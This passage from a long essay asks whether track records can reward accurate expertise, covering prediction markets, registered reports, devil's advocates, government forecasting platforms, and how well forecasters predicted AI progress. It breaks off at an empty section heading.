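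Written intelligence reports are harder to score because they mostly use words instead of numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had analysts read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts' own forecasts more accurate. But Mandel, a critic cited by Arb, found that analysts whose own forecasts were accurate also attributed accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The test may therefore have measured the analysts' accuracy more than the reports', which is a good argument for putting numbers in the reports.

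### Markets and public bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 62 cents and a trader correctly thinks the event has a 75% chance, buying the contract earns 13 cents on average. Such purchases push up the price, which serves as the market's forecast. People who stake more have more influence on the forecast, and traders make money by disagreeing with the crowd when the crowd is wrong.

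*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared markets with polls in the IARPA tournament, where the project had randomly assigned people to one or the other. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) later found no clear difference between markets and team polls. Who took part mattered more, since small groups of elite forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds in both.

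The tournament's markets used play money, so they can't show whether real losses make people more careful. Arb lists three studies that compared real-money with play-money markets. They found no significant difference in accuracy for American football or soccer, but real-money markets were more accurate for events outside sport. The evidence is thin, though it fits the pattern in finance, where having money at stake helps less than one might expect.

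A public bet is simpler, and whoever is wrong loses some pride as well as money. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich, whose forecast of mass famine had failed, that the prices of any five metals Ehrlich chose would fall over ten years, after inflation. All five fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Economists who later ran the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not, so Simon's win is weak evidence that he understood scarcity better, though people still cite it as proof. It is also hard to tell from one bet how confident each side was, since at even odds someone who thinks the chance is 51% should take the same side as someone who is certain.

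### Academics who predicted experiments

An experiment shows what each treatment does, so it can test the knowledge Cochrane claimed for economists, that of what a policy would do. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes. They varied about a paragraph of the instructions between groups, for instance offering some workers more pay and telling others how well people had done before. They gave 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results for three versions and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

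The academics predicted well as a group. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were off by 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for a typical individual. The average beat 96% of the individual academics, and averaging the forecasts of just five academics was much more accurate than relying on one.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer, although the academics had expected their highly cited colleagues to do better. Having written a paper on the topic of a treatment made no difference to accuracy. Students and online workers made larger errors about how much effort each treatment would produce, but they ranked the treatments as well as the academics did.

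People's accuracy in predicting the result of one treatment was a better guide to their accuracy on the others, especially for the non-academics. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope picked out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the academics by 15%. A ministry choosing a letter to persuade people to pay their taxes might therefore do better to test its advisers' predictions than to count their citations. But the experiment covered only one dull task, and people earn citations for things other than predicting results.

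### How many questions it takes

A forecaster's record reflects both skill and luck. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%.

| | Says 70% | Says 60% | Lead of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | 0.98 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The better forecaster's average lead is 0.7 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.02 per question. But the lead on a single question varies by 0.40 depending on the outcome, and its standard deviation is about 0.18, nine times the average. Over n questions, the standard error of the average lead (its typical error from luck) is 0.18 divided by the square root of n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 336 questions. After 20 questions, the worse forecaster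 will be ahead 23% of the time, and they will be tied 16% of the time.

Larger differences show up after fewer questions. A forecaster who always says 50% should fall two standard errors behind after 84. All these figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about one war may amount to little more than one, because a single ceasefire could settle them all.

It takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose writer took part in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that anyone with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. A finance ministry with eight forecasters has too few people to select them this way.

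One faster method is to score people against the crowd's average forecast instead of the outcome. In the example above, if the crowd says 70%, the forecaster who says 60% is ten points off whatever happens. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* tested this idea on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. But this method penalises anyone who is right when the crowd is wrong. If people's careers depended on such a score, they would have the same reason to herd as Scharfstein and Stein's managers.

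Another approach is to test forecasters in advance. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that, according to its abstract, explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. Telling the Future gives lower figures of more than 60% for a version that includes some real forecasting questions and about 40% for one with only reasoning tasks, such as continuing a pattern. The test is better at identifying bad forecasters than the very best. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock published another method in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (*Management Science*, 2025).

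### What scores can miss

Forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. Someone who gives 99% to near-certainties will score about 0.02, while an equally honest expert who forecasts events with a 70% chance will average 0.42. In 6,761 forecasts by experts, Nane and Cooke found that differences between the questions mattered more than differences between the experts. Organisers can fix this by giving everyone the same questions, or by comparing each forecast with other people's answers to the same question, but they can still choose a poor set of questions. IARPA's tournament used only questions whose answers seemed to have a probability between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This left out the near-certainties that, as Caplan complained, make up much of what experts know.

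Many important questions take too long to settle. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few people have made scored public forecasts over long periods. Tetlock has some because he asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. In a 2024 paper, he and three colleagues reported that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. This suggests that short-range contests may undervalue some kinds of expertise.

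Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to learn from even when the government adopts the policy. Suppose an economist says there is a 60% chance of a recession within two years if the central bank raises interest rates. If the bank raises them, we still can't tell from the score whether the economist understood the effect of higher rates, because central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is already unusual. DellaVigna and Pope avoided this problem by assigning treatments at random, but no central bank will set interest rates that way.

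Scores are close to useless for judging predictions of rare disasters. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year, and one adviser says 1% while another says it can't happen. The first adviser's expected advantage is only 0.0002 a year, which by the earlier calculation would take about 1,600 years to reach two standard errors. The logarithmic score used in some tournaments would give the second adviser an infinite penalty, but only after a pandemic started. Taleb has long argued that the size of such disasters matters more than anyone's estimate of their probability. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in 2023 that choosing between better probabilities and more awareness of systemic risk is a "false dichotomy".

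People often score experts informally, by asking after a disaster who predicted it, which favours alarmists. Suppose there are three recessions in 20 years, and one pundit gives a 90% chance of recession every year while another gives 15%. The first would get credit for predicting all three, even though the second's forecasts matched how often recessions happened.

| Average Brier score | Always says 90% | Always says 15% |
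|---|---|---|
| In the three recession years | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| In all 20 years | 1.38 | 0.26 |

In each recession, the first pundit will look much wiser than the second, though the second is far more accurate overall. Praising the few economists who foresaw the 2008 crash risks the same mistake unless someone also checks what they predicted in other years. Mouynes's scorecard has a similar problem, since it starts from the events that moved markets and doesn't penalise outlooks for warning of things that never happened.

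Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. If a regulator announces that a bank has a 40% chance of failing, depositors will probably withdraw their money and cause it to fail, and the regulator will get a poor score for saying only 40%. Warnings that people act on, such as those about the year 2000 computer bug, also score badly. The regulator could share the forecast privately and publish it later, although the people who see it might still act on it and affect the result. It could also forecast what would happen if nobody acted, but that forecast usually can't be scored because somebody does act.

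### Schools of thought and language models

Scorekeepers could compare schools of thought instead of individuals. Neorealists, for example, explain world politics mostly by states' competition for power and security, while neo-institutionalists put more faith in international organisations. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock argues that such scores would be weak evidence of which theory is true, because a theory describes what happens when other things are equal, which they never are, and a good forecaster also needs to know the particular case. But the scores would help governments decide how far to trust a school's adherents when they predict a policy's effects. A school could still score well by luck, though, if its members all answered the same ten questions.

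AI forecasts cost a few cents each, and a ministry could soon check whether its experts do better. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability. (The gap would be 0.034 on the scale used here, because ForecastBench counts only one of the two answers.) The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026. Professionals still beat the AI entrants in a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, but a report that July put AI level with superforecasters.

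High scores on these tests don't always reflect independent judgement. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, examined ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none reliably did better. One model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, so it may have done little more than repeat them. A human expert could also build a respectable record by copying prices, unless scorekeepers collected forecasts before showing anyone the price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection applies to most human tournaments too.

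Language models could also do the scorekeeping. Posner thought pundits escaped judgement partly because few readers check old predictions, and a model can search thousands of old columns for predictions and compare them with what happened. It would still have to interpret phrases like "quite possible", and its training data might include the outcome, which could bias the interpretation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a related problem, in which later information leaks into tests of how well models "predict" past events. People could check a sample of the grades to partly guard against such bias. A harder problem is that only clear predictions can be graded, so pundits who know a model will check their columns could protect themselves by being vaguer.

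## Other ways to reward accuracy, and why institutions rarely adopt them

Most scientific papers and policy memos contain no prediction clear enough to score. Other reforms are meant to reward accuracy without requiring probability estimates. For example, journals can accept studies before anyone knows the results, and organizations can assign someone to argue against a plan. Researchers have tested only some of these reforms against a comparison group.

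### Registered reports and paid checking

Journals usually decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, which favours exciting findings. With a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers stick to the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 others have since adopted it.

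In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The lower figure is easier to believe, since researchers are unlikely to predict their results correctly 96% of the time. But the format may not explain the whole gap, because researchers chose whether to use it, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because people already doubted those studies. Among the registered reports that tested something new, about half supported the hypothesis.

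The same year, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers review registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The reviewers rated the registered reports as clearly more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. That is evidence against the worry that the format suits only dull research, though again the studies weren't randomly assigned to formats.

Other schemes pay people to find mistakes after publication. ERROR, a programme started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of any errors. Economists who wrote comments for the *American Economic Review* got no such reward. Authors who take part get 250 francs, and another 250 if the reviewers find little wrong. But authors can refuse, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. The programme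 also has no comparison group yet.

Gelman's *Reputational incentives and post-publication review* (2017) proposed a penalty that is easier to impose. Researchers gain attention by publishing striking claims, so he thinks they should lose some respect if they refuse to correct errors in them, and that critics should keep naming those who refuse. He thought economists already did this fairly well, but there is evidence that critical comments don't change how often economics papers are cited, which suggests he overestimated them.

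### Organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and say in advance which results would count against each of them, often with a neutral colleague as referee. This should make it harder for the loser to explain away the result. Daniel Kahneman, who championed the method, used it in a dispute of his own. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data and agreed in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, but levels off among the unhappiest fifth or so.

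Not every collaboration ends so well. A large test of two theories of consciousness, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both, and their supporters mostly kept their theories. Nobody has compared similar disputes with and without the method, and people who agree to such a test are probably more open to changing their minds anyway. (The next section describes one about the risks of AI.)

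Devil's advocates, assigned to argue against whatever the group favours, have been tested better. Janis recommended them as a remedy for groupthink. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, some groups of business students sought consensus on a company's strategy, while in other groups half the members had to criticise the other half's proposals. The groups with assigned critics made better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

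Appointing someone to argue the other side seems to help a group less than including someone who actually disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing the part, and that role-players could lead others to think up more support for the view they already held. In a German experiment with about 200 employees and managers, real disagreement also did more to stop groups from looking only for evidence on their own side. A committee chair might therefore do better to ask members for written opinions before the meeting and invite people who already disagree.

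A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or an assessment from outside. The Senate committee that investigated the Iraq estimate criticized the agencies for not using red teams or devil's advocates. But red teams are hard to evaluate. Before American forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, some CIA analysts put the chance that he was there at 95%, while a member of a red team put it at 40%. He was there, so the analysts scored better, with a Brier score of 0.005 against 0.72 for the red-team member. A single case proves little about either, and a red team can be useful by exposing weak evidence for a correct conclusion.

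Some organisations also protect people who object. Since 1971 American diplomats have been able to send criticism of policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Senior staff must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. Twenty-three people at the embassy in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and the Taliban took the city a month later. But leaders can still discourage dissent. When about 1,000 diplomats objected to President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they could "get with the program" or leave. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the channel's objections diplomats would have raised anyway.

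### When publishing failures encourages risk

The promise to publish any result could also change which projects researchers choose. Lukyanov's *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) models a researcher who chooses between a risky project and a safe one. Peers judge the researcher by the outcome only if it stays on the public record.

Suppose competent researchers succeed at risky projects 60% of the time and others 30%. Peers think a famous researcher is 80% likely to be competent, so that researcher's reputation is 80. The chance of success is then 54%. A success would raise the researcher's reputation to 89, and a published failure would lower it to 70. If every result counted, the researcher's reputation after a risky project would still average 80.

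Now suppose journals publish every success but only 20% of failures, and that a study left in a drawer earns its author no credit at all. Journals publish 90% of safe studies, which leave reputations unchanged. The expected credit from a risky project is

reputation × (0.6 × share of successes published + 0.4 × share of failures published).

| Expected credit | Famous researcher (reputation 80) | Unknown researcher (reputation 20) |
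|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 72 | 18 |
| Risky project, 20% of failures published | 54.4 | 13.6 |
| Risky project, 90% of failures published | 76.8 | 19.2 |

When journals publish few failures, the famous researcher loses 17.6 points by choosing the risky project, and the unknown one loses 4.4. If both would enjoy the risky project enough to give up to 10 points for it, only the unknown researcher would choose it. Both would choose it with registered reports, which raise the share of failures that get published.

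Lukyanov predicts that when journals adopt registered reports, well-known researchers will take more risks and succeed at a smaller share of their risky projects, because they will no longer limit themselves to the most promising ones. The paper explains how to test these predictions but presents no data.

The result depends on a hidden failure being worth nothing, which seems reasonable for people who must publish to keep their jobs. But an official whose failed project goes unnoticed usually keeps their standing. If the famous expert in the example were such an official and every failure stayed hidden, taking the risk would give an expected reputation of about 85, compared with 80 for playing safe. Exposing failures would then make the official more cautious, though it might make a scientist bolder.

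### Paying an adviser whose project failed

An organisation could instead protect advisers from the consequences of failure. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) consider an adviser who, out of concern for reputation, requires too much confidence in a project before recommending it. They show that the organisation can lower this threshold more cheaply by paying the adviser after a failure than by paying a bonus for success.

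In one numerical example, the organisation wants to hear about every project with at least a 51% chance of success. The projects advisers then recommend have an average chance of 63%. Suppose an adviser who is only 51% sure of a project needs an extra $1,000 in expected pay to recommend it.

| | Size of each payment | Payments per 100 recommendations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus after a success | $1,961 | 63 | about $123,500 |
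| Payment after a failure | $2,041 | 37 | about $75,500 |

Both payments are worth $1,000 on average to the hesitant adviser, but paying for failure costs the organisation 39% less. Most success bonuses go to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway, while failures come more often from the doubtful projects the organisation is trying to encourage.

In the example, the payment is only about 7% of what the adviser personally loses when a project fails, so the adviser would still want the project to succeed. A promise not to count the failure in the next appraisal would serve the same purpose as cash. American pilots have similar protection. If they promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a scheme run by NASA, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty.

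Lukyanov and colleagues also find that an organisation should never try to remove all the excess caution, because the last few projects it would gain barely break even and it would have to pay for them. Their model leaves out effort, which may matter a great deal in practice, because an adviser protected against failure has less reason to investigate a project thoroughly.

### What buyers of expertise want

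Many organisations could track how accurate their experts are, but don't. Robin Hanson's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, published in Cato Unbound, describes his attempts to sell companies prediction markets in which their own staff would forecast sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. Hanson had also heard that a media company near Washington had dropped a large project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. He added that television stations don't usually choose their weather forecasters for accuracy.

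Hanson concluded that people who pay for expertise often want something else, such as association with impressive people. A gloomy forecast might also break up the coalition a manager needs to support a project. If the project fails, a record of respected colleagues' doubts makes its manager an easy scapegoat. Managers may also prefer not to know the true odds of meeting a deadline, because staff work hardest when they think they might meet it but aren't sure.

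Hanson compared forecasting with punctuality. Reliable clocks didn't make everyone punctual, and people arrive on time only where others think less of them for being late. If the comparison holds, better scoring methods won't help much on their own. Hanson wanted governments to legalise betting on disputed questions, and thought that people who argue in public but refuse to bet should feel ashamed.

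Betting has since become much easier in the United States. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold, estimates trading on prediction markets at about $500 billion a year, much of it on basketball players' statistics or the price of bitcoin five minutes later. Hanson's legal obstacle has mostly gone, but the respect for accuracy he hoped for has not clearly followed, which fits his diagnosis better than his remedy.

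His evidence was mostly anecdotal, though, and he had been selling a product that institutions didn't want. There are simpler explanations. Somebody has to write the questions and persuade busy staff to answer them. Many important questions can't be scored in time to be useful, and senior experts can refuse to take part.

Decision-makers may also have good reason not to care about a more accurate estimate. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $1 million and being caught in an attack would cost $10 million. The government should evacuate if the chance of an attack is above 10%, so learning that the chance is 40% rather than 20% would not change the decision. Similarly, President Obama said he had treated bin Laden's presence in the compound as roughly a 50-50 chance, and he ordered the raid anyway.

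In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former British Treasury adviser who now heads the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, writes that officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and that a minister's staff may send back a memo as too technical if it contains percentages. The adviser thinks forecasts are most useful when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

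### Forecasting inside two governments

The American government's first attempt at a prediction market, which Hanson helped design, was to cover political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

The intelligence agencies tried again in 2010 with a prediction market on their classified network. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that no office would take responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while, then returned it to IARPA, which had helped create it but said that running a finished system wasn't its job. Funding ended in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to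 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from IARPA's forecasting tournament in such reports, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training.

The researchers asked 25 national security professionals how projects like these could last, and sorted the obstacles they mentioned.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
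|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' lack of incentive to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of unfamiliar methods | 8% |

One interviewee thought middle managers would fear the market because it would "create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another pointed out that it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's. Experts with these objections can defeat a scoring system by ignoring it. But 60% of the interviewees would have required analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared this would become a formality.

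These opinions come from a small group, many of whom the researchers knew through earlier forecasting projects. mwstory, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, calls much of the emphasis on politics and ignorance self-serving, since it lets forecasters blame their customers. Analysts who doubted the market also had some reason for doing so. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed the study that found the market more accurate than written reports.

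Still, the market was legal, already running and free for analysts to consult, and few interviewees called it hard to use, so neither cost nor law can explain why analysts hardly ever cited it. Leaders' lack of interest is harder to interpret. They might have wanted protection from blame, as Hanson would say, or they might have found that the percentages wouldn't change what they did. Nobody seems to have checked whether leaders resisted forecasts mainly when these threatened their plans, which would suggest the first explanation, or ignored welcome and unwelcome forecasts alike, which would suggest the second.

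Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. In October 2020, their forecasts correctly suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique than officials had assumed, and analysts looked at the country more closely.

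Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited Cosmic Bazaar as proof that such platforms could succeed in government, and reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was still looking for a company to supply and run a forecasting platform. But by about May 2026, Cosmic Bazaar had closed. Ingber reported in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that its work might resume at a London think tank.

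A public American forecasting platform, meant to inform policy, also closed after passing from Georgetown University to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND. RAND has kept an archive of the platform's 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still support forecasting, arguing in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that it should supplement rather than replace analysts' existing methods.

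Real-money prediction markets have given governments a new reason for caution. According to Small Wars Journal's *After insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (2026), prosecutors accused an American soldier in April of using classified information to win $400,000 by betting that the United States would capture Venezuela's leader. Insider trading makes a market more accurate, but it may also reveal a military operation in advance.

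There is no public record of a British or American government decision that changed because of these forecasts. The closest case is the extra attention to Mozambique. Classified decisions could have changed secretly, and a forecast might influence a discussion without appearing in the final report. But the 2026 essay on funding estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement alone have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and its writer can't point to a decision that was demonstrably better as a result. One reader replied that he had used prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference centre. Few governments seem to have tried tying an action to a forecast in advance, as he did.

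Central banks come closer, since they set interest rates partly using their own inflation forecasts. After inflation in Britain rose above 11% in 2022, the Bank of England commissioned an outside review of its forecasting from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. The Bank's *Learning from forecast errors* now describes how its staff evaluate their forecasts and invites outside experts to examine the models.

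## Forecasts of AI progress as a test

AI is changing so quickly that forecasts about it can often be checked within a year or two. Academics have made such forecasts. So have superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team picked for their accuracy on questions about world events, and the heads of AI companies, whose wealth depends on the technology. We can therefore check whether people with a record of accuracy, or with money at stake, judged a new subject better than academics, who answer mainly to their peers.

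### Eighteen months of surprises

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work, by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that he had been too cautious. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

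The table gives some of his examples. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales expressed as a yearly figure.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
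| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in maths | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's maths and programming forecasts were too low even though they were higher than most people's. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving, by December 2027, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in maths, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

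Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have been too optimistic in one forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026.

He blames his low forecasts mainly on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects it to gain two points a year will forecast 12% four years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 64%. People can make both mistakes even when they aren't thinking about their careers or allies.

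### Which forecasts to count

Todd began with his own record, using the numbers from his 2025 article and the formal forecasts he had made as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). He compared these with other panellists' answers and added some well-known forecasts from elsewhere. The panel's questions offer some protection against hindsight, because its organisers wrote them before anyone knew the answers. But the questions are not independent, since a model that reasons better will score higher in both maths and programming, and will probably sell better too.

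The ranking is also an imperfect comparison of academics with people who have money at stake. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and essays, where they can choose the subject and the wording.

Whether those leaders were only "slightly" too optimistic depends on how we treat lateness. Todd says that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 would have done pretty well. But something promised within six months that arrives after 18 has taken three times as long as promised. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls the loudest predictions. Of the five it lists as having come due by August 2026, only one was correct. The misses include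 Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is small and was chosen for loudness, so it can't show how accurate company leaders usually are.

Sceptics were sometimes right too. Marcus forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as correct. It also grades as false someone else's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which is harsh because the estimate left a 40% chance that none would.

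Some enthusiasts forecast AI progress well and were not consistently too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one software test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, but they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Volunteers who expected machines to overtake workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

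AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress, either. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their estimates with events up to 2023, and at first glance the estimates looked "just right".

### A tournament about human extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear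 war.

The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that this would be puzzling if participants had spent four months weighing the evidence impartially. It would be less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no result would embarrass them any time soon. As evidence, Karger and colleagues point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

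We would expect that pattern if people are more careful when they will soon find out whether they were right. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, even if they were equally careful about both.

The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant doubted that written comments, often answered days later, were a good way to change minds about something so complicated.

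The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 settled questions. On AI, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, but the superforecasters did worse.

| What AI achieved | Probability specialists had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
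|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results all depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so they are closer to a single test than to four separate ones. On that test, the specialists' forecasts fit what happened two to four times as well as the superforecasters' did. The figure would be about 65 times if the results were unrelated, because we could then multiply the probabilities together.

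Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the specialists did worse. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which might look like insight in AI and wishful thinking in climate technology if each field were judged alone.

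The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore little reason to adopt the specialists' view of extinction risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

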